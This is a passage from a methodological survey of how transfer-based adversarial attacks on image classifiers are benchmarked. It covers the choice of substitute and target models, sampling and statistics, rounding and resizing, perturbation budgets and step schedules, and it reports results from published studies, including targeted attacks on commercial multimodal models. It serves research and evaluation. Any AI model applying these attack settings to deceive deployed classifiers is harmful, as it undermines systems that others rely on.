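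Recent papers choose different models. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) uses four transformers as substitutes and seven transformers and six convolutional networks as targets. None of the targets is an Inception network, although the paper keeps the 2017 budget of 16, ten steps and step size of 1.6. Wang's group kept ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception v3 and added MobileNet-v2, four transformers and five defences. Their choice preserves more continuity with earlier work, and it still showed that several attacks are weak against transformers.

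Keeping a few old targets alongside new ones also adds little computation, because each extra target needs only one forward pass per image, whereas each extra substitute means running the whole attack again. A sensible minimum is two substitutes, ResNet-50 and a ViT, tested on an old convolutional network, a modern one such as ConvNeXt, and at least two transformers. Hard targets belong in separate columns, and at least one should be a network that resists strong iterative attacks, because the "ens" Inceptions represent only one early kind of defence. A paper should give the library and version of every checkpoint and the attack rate for every substitute-target pair, since readers cannot recover these rates from an average.

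Some target models should also be held out until the attack is finished. The TA-Bench group tuned each method's settings on 500 separate images, but with the same ten networks as in the main comparison, so they repeated the test on fifteen further targets. Their general conclusions held, but the best combination changed from SE with DeiT-B, which had led narrowly on the original networks, to LinBP with ConvNeXt-B.

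## Choosing the test images and preparing them for the target

After choosing the models, a researcher needs to choose photographs to alter and decide how to feed the altered versions to each target. Most papers spend only a sentence or two on either choice, but both can affect the attack rate. Random variation in which 1,000 photographs are chosen can easily move the rate by three points, and one strong attack's rate fell by 27 points when the target randomly resized and padded its inputs.

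### The NIPS 2017 set and the validation set

Most papers take their photographs from either the 1,000 development images of the 2017 competition or the ImageNet validation set, which holds 50,000 labelled photographs. Papers that use the validation set often sample 1,000 images, but *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* and TA-Bench used 5,000.

The NIPS 2017 set is useful mainly because everyone alters the same photographs. All are 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the Inception networks. Each has a true label and a target label, so targeted attacks in different papers can aim at the same wrong classes. Hamner's *NIPS 2017*, an entry in the IEEE DataPort repository, describes the set as the competition's development images but has no files attached. Researchers therefore rely on copies from elsewhere, and a paper should name the copy it used.

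The set's photographs are easy for classifiers, which is a weakness. Kurakin and colleagues labelled them with a classifier's help, which probably favoured photographs that classifiers get right. Sharma and colleagues found that Inception v3 mislabels only 3.1% of the unaltered images, the adversarially trained IncRes-v2 3.5%, and NASNet, a newer network at the time, 1.9%. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) reports that Inception v3 has an accuracy of 78.0% on the standard ImageNet benchmark, so its error rate there is 22.0%, about seven times as high as on this set.

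The validation set has more photographs, and harder ones, in their original sizes, so a test can include the resizing that a working classifier would perform. But each paper draws its own sample, which others can't reproduce unless the authors publish the file names, as the TA-Bench group promised to do. Papers usually keep only the photographs that their models classify correctly, so the sample also depends on which models they use. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, applied this filter with seven networks, ranging from AlexNet to a large vision transformer, which left only 19,025 photographs, or 38% of the validation set. Without a network as weak as AlexNet, the filter would have kept more photographs, including harder ones, so two random samples of 1,000 "correctly classified" photographs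 can differ in difficulty if they were filtered with different models.

Petrov and Hospedales filtered much more strictly. They kept 496 photographs from five classes. Each photograph had been classified correctly by five networks, with a confidence of at least 0.98. They wanted photographs far from the decision boundaries, so that random changes would seldom succeed as attacks. This helps isolate the attack's contribution, but the resulting rates apply to photographs that are unusually hard to attack and come from a small part of ImageNet.

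It makes sense to test a new attack on both the NIPS 2017 set, for comparison with older papers, and a published list of 5,000 validation photographs, for a more precise estimate of its success rate. Using both takes six times as much computation as using the NIPS 2017 set alone.

### How far chance moves a rate

Suppose an attack fools the target on a share $p$ of $n$ randomly drawn photographs. Another draw would give a slightly different share. The usual 95% margin for this sampling error is

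$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest at a rate of 50% and shrinks towards either end.

| Photographs | Margin at a 50% rate | Margin at a 10% or 90% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 5,000 | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many photographs. If two papers use separately drawn samples of 1,000 photographs and both report rates near 50%, the margin on the difference is about 4.4 points, because both samples contribute error. These margins account only for the choice of photographs, not for any randomness in the attack or the choice of checkpoints. If a filter makes one pool easier than another, larger samples will not remove the resulting difference.

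Ozbulak's group measured how much the random choice of photographs affects transfer rates. They altered all 19,025 photographs with three attacks (PGD, MI-FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack), using each of the seven networks in turn as the substitute and the other six as targets. Then they drew 1,000 photographs at random, computed the transfer rates and repeated this 10,000 times. The lowest and highest rates differed by up to 12.5 points.

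The 12.5-point gap is close to what the formula predicts. At a rate near 50%, the standard error for 1,000 photographs is about 1.6 points. The highest of 10,000 draws normally lies nearly four standard errors above the average and the lowest equally far below, which makes a gap of about 12 points. A researcher draws only once, and 19 draws out of 20 fall within about three points of the average. The 12.5 points therefore show how badly luck could mislead someone, or how much a dishonest author could change the result by redrawing until it looked good.

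Their more useful finding is that some photographs transfer much more often than others. With seven networks there are 42 ordered pairs of substitute and target, so each photograph has 42 chances to transfer under each attack. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 photographs transferred fewer than five times and 1,743 more than 25 times. The group also applied ordinary noise and contrast changes, which need no gradient. These changed the label that at least one network gave to 9,615 photographs, about half the pool. The group calls such photographs fragile.

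Their experiment made the attack easier than it is in this benchmark. The budget was 38 on the 0–255 scale, more than twice the customary 16, and the group checked the targets after every step, which an attacker in this benchmark cannot do. At a budget of 16, probably less than half the pool would be fragile. Still, any reported rate includes some photographs that the target would have misclassified with random noise alone. Running random noise at the same budget as a control would measure that share, and would take one forward pass per photograph and target.

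A classifier's scores give a rough indication of how easily an image can be attacked. Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest class probability by the highest, so a ratio near 1 means the network nearly chose another label. This ratio's correlation with the number of successful transfers was 0.58 for PGD and 0.42 for MI-FGSM. When they dropped photographs at both extremes of the ratio, the gap between the highest and lowest attack rates across draws fell from 12.5 to 7.6 points. Part of that fall may come from the smaller pool, since draws from it share more photographs. Dropping the extremes also means that the rate applies only to photographs of middling difficulty.

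### Comparing two attacks on the same photographs

The margins above are not suited to comparing two attacks run on the same photographs. Both attacks tend to succeed on fragile photographs and fail on secure ones, so much of the random variation from the choice of photographs cancels out. Only the photographs on which one attack succeeds and the other fails help show which is better.

If attacks A and B are both tested on the same 100 photographs, A might fool the target on 52 and B on 43. The table shows two ways these totals could arise.

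| | Both succeed | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks mostly agree | 40 | 12 | 3 | 45 |
| Attacks often disagree | 20 | 32 | 23 | 25 |

An unpaired comparison would put a margin of error of about 14 points on the nine-point difference and show no clear difference between the attacks in either row. The paired test, McNemar's test, uses only the two middle columns. If the attacks were equally good, each photograph in those columns would be equally likely to favour A or B. In the first row, 12 of 15 favour A. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time, which is fair evidence that A is better. In the second row, 32 of 55 favour A, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 28% of the time.

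Readers cannot run this test from published percentages, because both rows give the same 52% and 43%. A paper needs to release the outcome for each photograph, or at least the two counts of disagreement for each pair of attacks.

Testing the same photographs on several targets does not multiply the evidence, because one photograph that is easy to attack may succeed on all of them. With 1,000 photographs and seven targets there are 7,000 outcomes, but a single photograph may account for seven successes. To estimate the margin of error for an average over targets, a researcher can use the bootstrap, which involves drawing photographs from the set at random with replacement, keeping all the outcomes of each photograph together, recomputing the average, and repeating this a few thousand times. The spread of the recomputed averages gives the margin of error.

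### Rounding and saving

Attacks compute pixel values as fractions, but common image files store each channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker who sends a file has to round the values. Rounding can undo an attack that looks for the smallest change that works, because such an attack leaves the image only just across the decision boundary.

*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) examined 20 published tools for making adversarial examples and found that rounding pixel values to whole numbers affected 14 of them. The paper's "success rate" is the share of images that work before rounding, and its "true success rate" is the share that still work afterwards. The difference divided by the first rate gives the share of successes lost. For example, if 90 of 100 images work before rounding and 72 work after it, the loss is 20%.

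Rounding matters more when an attack makes smaller changes to the image. Carlini and Wagner observed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that rounding rarely affects FGSM when the attack changes values by a tenth of the full scale, or about 25 out of 255. Their own attack made much smaller changes, so they could not ignore rounding. They rounded every image before scoring it and, when this spoiled the attack, tried to repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

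Rounding to whole numbers causes little error at the benchmark's usual settings. Ten steps of 1.6, each up or down, can move a value by 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8 or 16 in either direction. If the original value was a whole number, rounding shifts the result by at most 0.4, or 2.5% of the budget of 16, and cannot move it past a whole-number budget. Dropping the fraction instead of rounding can exceed the budget. For example, if the attack lowers a value from 120 to 104 but the computer stores the result as 103.9999, dropping the fraction gives 103, which is 17 away from the original.

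Even very coarse rounding does not reliably remove a large perturbation. Sharma's group tested a defence that kept only the two most significant bits of each value, leaving four levels spaced 64 apart, and expected it to erase changes of up to 32. The defence then classified the rounded images with five adversarially trained networks, but MI-FGSM on eight networks still succeeded on 60.4% of images. One likely reason is that many values lie near the border between two levels. For example, an increase from 120 to 136 crosses a border, so rounding enlarges the change from 16 to 64.

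Some papers pass the attack's floating-point numbers straight to the target without saving them as an image file. Wang and colleagues recommend instead saving every image in a standard format such as PNG or JPG before scoring it, because attackers in practice usually work with saved images.

PNG compression is lossless, so the target receives exactly the rounded values. JPG files use JPEG compression, which cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and stores the strength of each pattern approximately, usually with the least precision for the finest patterns. Adversarial perturbations often look like fine noise, so JPEG tends to remove part of them, and Kurakin and colleagues list it among the proposed defences. JPEG can also move a pixel further from the original than the budget allows. PNG is therefore the better format for the main result.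 A JPG result is best reported beside it as a separate test, with the compression quality stated.

### Resizing, cropping and normalising

A target may expect images of a different size from those the attack produced. The Inception networks normally take 299 by 299 pixels, and many ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers take 224 by 224. The common method, bilinear interpolation, computes each new pixel as a weighted average of neighbouring old ones. Write $x$ for the original photograph, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $R$ for the resizing. Apart from rounding,

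$$R(x+\delta) = R(x) + R(\delta)$$

so one can follow the perturbation through the resizing by itself. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, which means that no value in $R(\delta)$ can exceed the original budget. Many values shrink. If two neighbouring pixels carry changes of +16 and −16, a new pixel that falls midway between them carries no change at all, and one that falls a quarter of the way across carries +8. A perturbation made of broad patches of one sign survives this averaging much better than one that alternates from pixel to pixel.

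Even a tiny change in image size can weaken an attack. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), which describes the runner-up in that year's defence contest, tested an enlargement from 330 to 331 pixels a side and reported that this "can effectively destroy the transferability" of both single-step and iterative attacks. Most pixels near the edges of the enlarged image keep almost their old values, but each pixel near the middle is a nearly even mix of neighbouring pixels from the original.

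Later attacks can still succeed after random resizing. The full defence resizes each image at random, pads it at random to a fixed size, repeats this 30 times and averages the predictions of an adversarially trained IncRes-v2. Sharma's group tested that network with and without the random preprocessing. With it, the success rate of MI-FGSM images crafted on eight networks fell from 98.5% to 71.5%, even though IncRes-v2 was one of the eight. Their other attack, a trained generator, succeeded on 99.9% of images either way. The effect of resizing depends heavily on the attack, so including it in a benchmark may change how the attacks rank.

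The choice of resizing software also affects the success rate. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) describes an entry to a contest whose organisers measured the perturbation at 299 by 299 pixels, while the target models took images of several sizes. The contest's example code resized images with PIL, a Python imaging library. TensorFlow's bilinear resizing, in versions up to 1.13, gave different results from PIL's, and using it during the attack lowered the success rate. The entry stopped altering an image as soon as the attack worked, which left little margin for such a mismatch.

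Some researchers avoid interpolation. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet networks, found that resizing alone can significantly reduce transfer. The study instead cropped images that were too large for the target, keeping the centre, and added a white border to those that were too small. This leaves the remaining pixel values intact, which suits a study of whether two networks share weaknesses, but it is less informative about working classifiers that resize their inputs. Cropping also discards any changes outside the central square, and a 224 by 224 square contains only 56% of the pixels in a 299 by 299 image.

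*Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) gives an example of how fragile a perturbation can be, though a single photograph is weak evidence. A classifier labelled an altered photograph of a Labrador retriever "tennis ball" with 75.65% confidence. Removing one line of pixels lowered the confidence to 50.25%, and cropping slightly more changed the label to "golden retriever". The paper treats this as a return to the original class, but ImageNet has separate classes for the two breeds, so the attack would still count as a success under untargeted scoring.

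The last step, normalisation, converts pixel values to the scale used in training the network. The VGG networks in Keras, a deep-learning library, also need the red and blue channels swapped and a fixed average subtracted from each channel. A correct conversion does not weaken the perturbation, because it shifts and scales the altered and original images in the same way. An incorrect one can make the target misclassify unaltered photographs, and these errors then look like successful attacks.

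### The target's own preprocessing

Li and colleagues found that several earlier papers fed altered images directly into the target, while others only resized them to its input size. Wang's group shrinks the NIPS 2017 photographs to 224 by 224 at the start. TA-Bench instead preprocesses images for each target as that model's official implementation does. For ResNet-50, it resizes an altered image to 256 by 256 with bilinear interpolation, then passes the central 224 by 224 pixels to the network. The crop discards 23% of the resized image.

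Li's group measured the effect by making I-FGSM images on ResNet-50 with a budget of 8 and testing them with and without this preprocessing. The targets' average accuracy was 86.16% without it and 87.79% with it. Every target had classified the unaltered photographs correctly, so these figures correspond to attack success rates of about 13.8% and 12.2%. The 1.6-point drop is nearly an eighth of the attack's successes without preprocessing. The group observed similar drops with other substitutes and attacks.

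Part of the difference may come from errors the targets make on unperturbed photographs. If the group selected its 5,000 photographs with the official preprocessing in place, some targets would misclassify a few of them once it was removed. Running the unperturbed photographs through each target with and without the preprocessing would separate these errors from the effect of the attack.

Li and colleagues recommend that the attacker resize images to the substitute's default input size without cropping them. Cropping would leave the attacker with no gradient for the outer part of the image, which an unknown target might use.

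The same check is useful on unaltered photographs before any attack runs. The researcher saves the originals as PNG files, loads them again and passes them through each target's complete preprocessing. Each target's accuracy on a random, unfiltered validation sample should be close to the published figure for its checkpoint. If it falls well short, the likely causes are a wrong pixel scale, swapped colour channels or class labels in a different order.

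## Setting the perturbation budget and the number of steps

After choosing the models and photographs, the researcher sets the perturbation budget, which limits how much the attack may change each photograph, and the number of steps the attack may take. Both settings can change the attacks' success rates and their ranking. In one large comparison, an attack that ranked 20th of 25 against Inception v3 at a budget of 8 ranked second at a budget of 16.

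### Measuring the change

Papers limit the size of a perturbation $\delta$ with $n$ values by one of two norms:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2}$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, an attack may change each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. An $\ell_2$ budget lets the attack trade the number of values it changes against the size of each change. With a budget of 5 on the 0–1 scale, it could change 25 values by their full range and leave the rest unchanged, or change every value by about 3.3 out of 255.

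An $\ell_\infty$ budget sets the same limit on each pixel value at any image size, but an $\ell_2$ budget does not. With pixel values scaled to [0, 1], an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 spread evenly over the image allows a change of about 3.3/255 per value at 224 by 224 pixels and about 2.5/255 at 299 by 299. A paper that uses the $\ell_2$ norm therefore has to state the image size and the pixel scale. There is also no fixed conversion between the two kinds of budget. A perturbation that moves every value of the 224 by 224 image by 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ norm of 12.2, far above 5.

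### Where the usual values come from

The customary budget of 16 was originally the top of a range. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's 2016 paper tested budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 scale. For adversarial training, they drew a new budget between 0 and 16 for every example, because a network trained on one fixed budget became robust only to that budget. The 2017 contest kept 16 as the upper limit, and Dong and colleagues fixed the budget at 16 in the setup that later papers copied.

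For TA-Bench, Li and colleagues added an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 alongside the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and chose both to keep the perturbations "almost imperceptible". Other values are less common. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) allows a budget of 20 in its targeted tests. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* uses 4/255 by default, which it presents as a harder test, and also reports results under the conventional settings.

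### How the rate grows with the budget

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made the earliest measurement on ImageNet, using one copy of Inception v3 as the substitute and another as the target. The transfer rate rose with the budget for every attack they tried. When the budget increased from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the substitute grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%.

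A linear approximation suggests why the target needs a larger budget than the substitute. Suppose the attack adds $\epsilon s$ to the image, where $s$ is a pattern of +1s and −1s. The loss of the target, $J_T$, then changes by about

$$\epsilon \; s\cdot\nabla_x J_T(x)$$

The pattern $s$ follows the substitute's gradient, so its product with that gradient is as large as possible, and a small $\epsilon$ is enough to move the image across the substitute's decision boundary. The target's gradient points in a rather different direction, so its product with $s$ is smaller, and moving the image across the target's decision boundary requires a larger $\epsilon$.

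*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes a much broader comparison, testing 23 attacks and a PGD baseline at budgets of 8 and 16 on 5,000 validation photographs. The table gives success rates for seven of these methods. DI randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation, and FIA disrupts the middle-layer features that matter most to the substitute's decision. The RFA results use a substitute adversarially trained at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8. CDA trains a generator, as GAPF does, but computes the loss from the classifier's final output instead of its inner features. The iterative attacks use a ResNet-50 substitute, and the two generators use ResNet-152.

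| Attack | DenseNet-121, budget 8 | DenseNet-121, budget 16 | Inception v3, budget 8 | Inception v3, budget 16 | ViT-B, budget 8 | ViT-B, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.9% | 79.6% | 28.0% | 43.6% | 12.7% | 21.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 67.2% | 85.7% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 17.3% | 31.4% |
| DI | 91.6% | 99.0% | 46.4% | 69.8% | 20.7% | 36.9% |
| FIA | 84.1% | 97.5% | 58.4% | 88.4% | 26.2% | 61.8% |
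| RFA | 22.7% | 77.7% | 32.5% | 81.1% | 17.6% | 73.3% |
| GAPF | 93.5% | 99.6% | 49.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% | 72.5% |
| CDA | 45.4% | 99.2% | 34.4% | 97.8% | 15.9% | 82.1% |

Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 helped every attack, but the gains varied widely. On Inception v3, PGD gained about 16 points, FIA 30 and CDA 63. The ranking of the attacks also changed, although many of the broad patterns held and Zhao and colleagues describe the findings at the two budgets as consistent. CDA rose from twentieth to second on Inception v3. On both that model and DenseNet-121, it was behind MI-FGSM at 8 and well ahead at 16.

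The group attributes RFA's weak results at a budget of 8 to its substitute having learned to resist perturbations of exactly that size. They suggest that TTP, a generator for targeted attacks, has to draw features of the target class into the image, and that a small budget is too tight for this. A small budget may limit CDA in a similar way, since its perturbations also form large, regular patterns.

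Testing only at a budget of 16 can hide differences between strong attacks. Three attacks in the table score at least 99% on DenseNet-121 at 16, all within a point of each other, but range from 45.4% to 93.5% at 8. On harder targets, a weak attack's score at 8 can be close to the error rate without any attack. PGD scores 12.7% on ViT-B at 8, but ViT-B already misclassified 5.3% of the unaltered photographs because the group had filtered them with only the four convolutional networks.

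### Whether a budget of 16 is visible

Papers often justify the budget by calling the changes imperceptible. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption with several measures of image similarity, three of which appear below. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the mean squared change with the largest possible pixel value. One can convert it to a typical change per value on the 0–255 scale:

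$$\text{typical change} \approx 255 \times 10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20}$$

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and equals 1 if they are identical. LPIPS compares the features that the two images produce inside a neural network, and equals 0 if they are identical. The typical changes are approximate because they are calculated from the published average PSNR.

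| Attack | Typical change, budget 16 | SSIM, budget 16 | LPIPS, budget 16 | SSIM, budget 8 | LPIPS, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 0.866 | 0.058 |
| DI | 10.2 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 0.864 | 0.062 |
| FIA | 12.0 | 0.647 | 0.225 | 0.833 | 0.086 |
| MI-FGSM | 14.6 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 0.816 | 0.104 |
| RFA | 15.1 | 0.751 | 0.226 | 0.884 | 0.074 |
| CDA | 15.7 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 0.796 | 0.103 |

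Attacks with the same $\ell_\infty$ budget use different amounts of it. PGD changes a typical pixel value by 10 out of the allowed 16, and MI-FGSM by nearly 15. This is some evidence that momentum helps partly by using more of the budget, but the comparison is not clean because the momentum attacks ran for 10 steps and most others for 50. The size of the change also doesn't fully explain transfer, since DI changes the image about as much as PGD does but beat PGD by 19 points on DenseNet-121.

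The measures sometimes give different rankings of how much an image has been altered. RFA has one of the largest typical changes in the table but the best SSIM, even better than PGD's. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to smooth perturbations that leave the photograph's structure mostly intact. By these measures, almost all the other attacks were more perceptible than PGD, and those that transferred best tended to alter the image most visibly.

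None of these numbers marks the point at which people start to notice a change. The group also ran a study in which ten graduate students judged 3,000 pairs of altered images, choosing the one of higher quality or answering that the two were similar. Images from generators were rated worst. But the students never compared altered images with the originals, and all of them already knew about adversarial examples, so the study ranks the attacks by visual quality but doesn't show whether an ordinary viewer would notice a perturbation of 16.

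The available evidence does not support calling a perturbation of 16 "imperceptible". Noise of this size can shift pixel values by up to 6% of the full range in either direction and is likely to show in smooth areas such as sky. A budget of 8 keeps the images much closer to the originals. It cuts PGD's LPIPS distance to a third, and even MI-FGSM at 8 scores better than PGD at 16 on both SSIM and LPIPS.

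A classifier can also use perturbations to identify the attack. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of the 24 methods had produced an image. It was right 60.43% of the time, against about 4% for guessing, and it classified the images from generators perfectly. The target model's wrong answers also help identify the attack. For example, the target classified almost all the CDA images as "harp". A second classifier, given only the target's five highest-ranked labels, identified the attack 18.5% of the time. Neither experiment included unaltered photographs, so the results show that attacks leave distinct traces but don't measure how reliably a defender could separate altered images from clean ones.

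### What a schedule of steps allows

With the usual ten steps of 1.6, a pixel value can only just reach the edge of a budget of 16. In longer runs, it can cover that distance many times over. The last column of the table gives the total distance the steps could cover, divided by the budget.

| Schedule | Budget | Steps | Step size | Distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, untargeted | 16 | 10 | 1.6 | 1 |
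| Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio | 16 | 20 | 1 | 1.25 |
| A longer run, for illustration | 16 | 50 | 2 | 6.25 |
| Li and colleagues, TA-Bench | 8 | 100 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, targeted | 16 | 300 | 1.6 | 30 |

The spare distance lets an attack correct early mistakes. Suppose the first three gradients push a pixel value down and all later ones push it up. On the ten-step schedule, the value falls by 4.8, then climbs by 11.2 and ends at +6.4, short of the upper limit of +8. On the TA-Bench schedule, it falls by 3, then reaches the limit after 11 more steps, with 86 steps left. Clipping then holds it there unless the gradient changes sign again.

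The effect of increasing the number of steps $T$ depends on the step size. If the step size is $\epsilon/T$, a larger $T$ makes each step smaller but leaves the total distance the steps can cover unchanged. If the step size is fixed, a larger $T$ increases that distance and allows more revisions to earlier changes. Readers therefore need both the number of steps and the step size to interpret a paper's setting.

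### Untargeted attacks

Basic attacks can lose transferability as they take more steps. When Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 using one to ten steps at a budget of 16, I-FGSM's success rate on the unseen models gradually declined, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They took this as further evidence for their overfitting explanation.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended previous curves from ten steps to 100 in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier version of their 2023 study. All three momentum attacks they tested converged within ten steps, and further steps either brought no gain or lowered the success rate. They recommend stopping such attacks early. In the 2023 version, the same decline appeared when the target was a ViT or a specially defended model.

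The group found that attacks using input augmentation, feature disruption or a modified substitute had not converged after ten steps, so it gave them 50. *Seeking Flat Minima*, which uses a budget of 4/255, also varies the number of steps, with 200 for attacks without momentum and ten for those with it. Its stated reason is that stopping too early makes many attacks look weaker than they are.

The best step size may also depend on the target model. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) compares ten step sizes on the Inception set. Going from 10 to 50 steps raised the success rate on the three undefended targets by 6.9% on average. Large steps converged faster and worked better on these targets, but small steps worked better on the three ensemble adversarially trained models.

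Using the same number of steps for every attack can decide how the attacks rank. Momentum attacks are near their peak after ten steps, while the others still need more. By 100 steps the others have finished, but plain MI-FGSM may be past its peak. TA-Bench used 100 steps, which did little harm to momentum when it was combined with random changes to the input. In its search for a strong back-end attack, the best three combinations used three different forms of momentum, and their average target accuracies were between 42.42% and 42.46%. Perhaps the random changes prevent the overfitting that otherwise sets in.

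### Targeted attacks and the finding of 2021

Team FatFingers' near-zero targeted rates in the 2017 contest came from attacks of only ten steps. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020; published at NeurIPS 2021) argued that researchers had stopped targeted attacks too soon. Earlier studies typically ran them for 20 steps or fewer, a habit carried over from untargeted attacks. The paper's convergence curves showed that targeted attacks needed many more steps than untargeted ones, which converged quickly.

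Part of their explanation for the difference is that many directions lead to some wrong class, but a targeted attack has to find features of a particular class that the target model also uses. Ranking attacks while they are still improving is a poor way to tell which is better. The three researchers also point out that a real attacker has no reason to stop after 20 steps when a few hundred more take little compute.

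More steps were not enough by themselves. The group compared three additions to the basic attack: momentum, DI, and TI, which smooths the gradient to imitate small shifts of the image. DI alone produced substantial targeted transfer, momentum or TI alone made little difference, and all three together worked best. DI randomly resizes the image at every step, which keeps the attack from relying on details that matter only to the substitute at one size. According to the paper, this simple method outperformed methods that train extra models for each target class.

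The other change was to the loss. Let $z_t$ be the substitute's score for the target label before conversion to a probability, and $p_t$ the probability itself. Cross-entropy minimises $-\log p_t$, and the proposed logit loss minimises $-z_t$. Their derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

As the attack succeeds on the substitute, $p_t$ approaches 1 and the cross-entropy derivative shrinks towards zero. It is only −0.01 when $p_t$ is 0.99. Zhao, Liu and Larson conclude that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, while the logit loss continues to provide a gradient.

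This explanation is probably incomplete, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. Written out in full, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L_{CE} = (1-p_t)\Big(\sum_{j\neq t} q_j\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_t\Big), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}$$

The factor $1-p_t$ shrinks every entry of the gradient equally, so it leaves the signs unchanged until the numbers become too small for the computer to represent. MI-FGSM also rescales each gradient before adding it to the accumulated gradient. The two losses still differ in direction, because cross-entropy uses part of each step to lower the scores of rival classes, while the logit loss only raises the score of the target label. The Carlini–Wagner loss also works on raw scores but sets the target label against its strongest rival. It did consistently worse than the logit loss, which fits this explanation.

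In 2018, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* found that the effect of adding steps to a targeted attack depended on step size. It tested three ensembles of substitute models at a budget of 20, counting an attack as successful when the chosen label was among the target model's top five predictions. The best step size was about 15, three quarters of the budget. Adding steps made the attack worse when the step size was 5 and better when it was large. The paper suggests that small steps settle into a solution specific to the substitutes, while large steps keep exploring. Random resizing may have the same effect as large steps in the later recipe, which would explain why long runs with small steps work there.

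### What later tests found

Later results mostly confirm the finding. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports targeted success rates at five step counts for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, all using the logit loss. Its method, RAP, first shifts the image in the direction that most weakens the attack and computes the gradient there, to find a solution that survives small disturbances. The late version does this only after 100 steps. Admix blends part of another photograph into the image.

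| Attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| DI | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| DI with RAP | 0.0% | 3.8% | 6.6% | 7.7% | 7.9% |
| DI with late RAP | 0.2% | 1.2% | 10.2% | 9.4% | 10.1% |
| Admix | 1.4% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Admix with RAP | 0.6% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% | 17.1% |
| Admix with late RAP | 1.4% | 5.7% | 18.5% | 19.2% | 19.6% |

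The ranking of the Admix variants changes twice as the number of steps increases. After ten steps, RAP appears to make Admix slightly worse. After 100, it adds nearly nine points, while the late-start version shows no benefit because it has not started yet. From 200 steps on, the late-start version leads. Most of the gains come by step 200, and the changes between 200 and 400 steps are too small to support any conclusion. Plain I-FGSM stays near zero throughout, so more steps help only an attack that has something else to keep it from overfitting.

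Momentum attacks show the same weakness in targeted tests as in untargeted ones. In the 2023 study by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, the targeted success rates of MI-FGSM and a close relative stayed below 3% and declined with extra steps. PI, a variant that looks ahead using only the latest gradient, kept improving and reached 9.4% on average. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, describes an experiment in which most, but not all, targeted attacks improved when extended from 40 to 100 steps.

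By 2026, Wang and colleagues treated 300 steps as standard for targeted attacks. In their tests with ResNet-50 as the substitute, the logit attack reached the chosen label 22.8% of the time on VGG-16 and 19.4% on Inception v3. The rates for Po+Trip, an older loss designed to stop the gradient from shrinking, were 5.0% and 7.7%. On ResNet-50 itself, however, Po+Trip succeeded 100.0% of the time and the logit attack 57.2%. Success on the substitute is therefore a poor predictor of whether a targeted attack will transfer.

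*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also tests 300 steps, but outside this benchmark, in targeted attacks on six commercial models that process both images and text. The average success rate rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then was 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500. With 100 image pairs per model, the differences after 300 steps could easily be due to chance, so the success rate seems to level off around 300 steps rather than peaking there.

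### Choosing the settings

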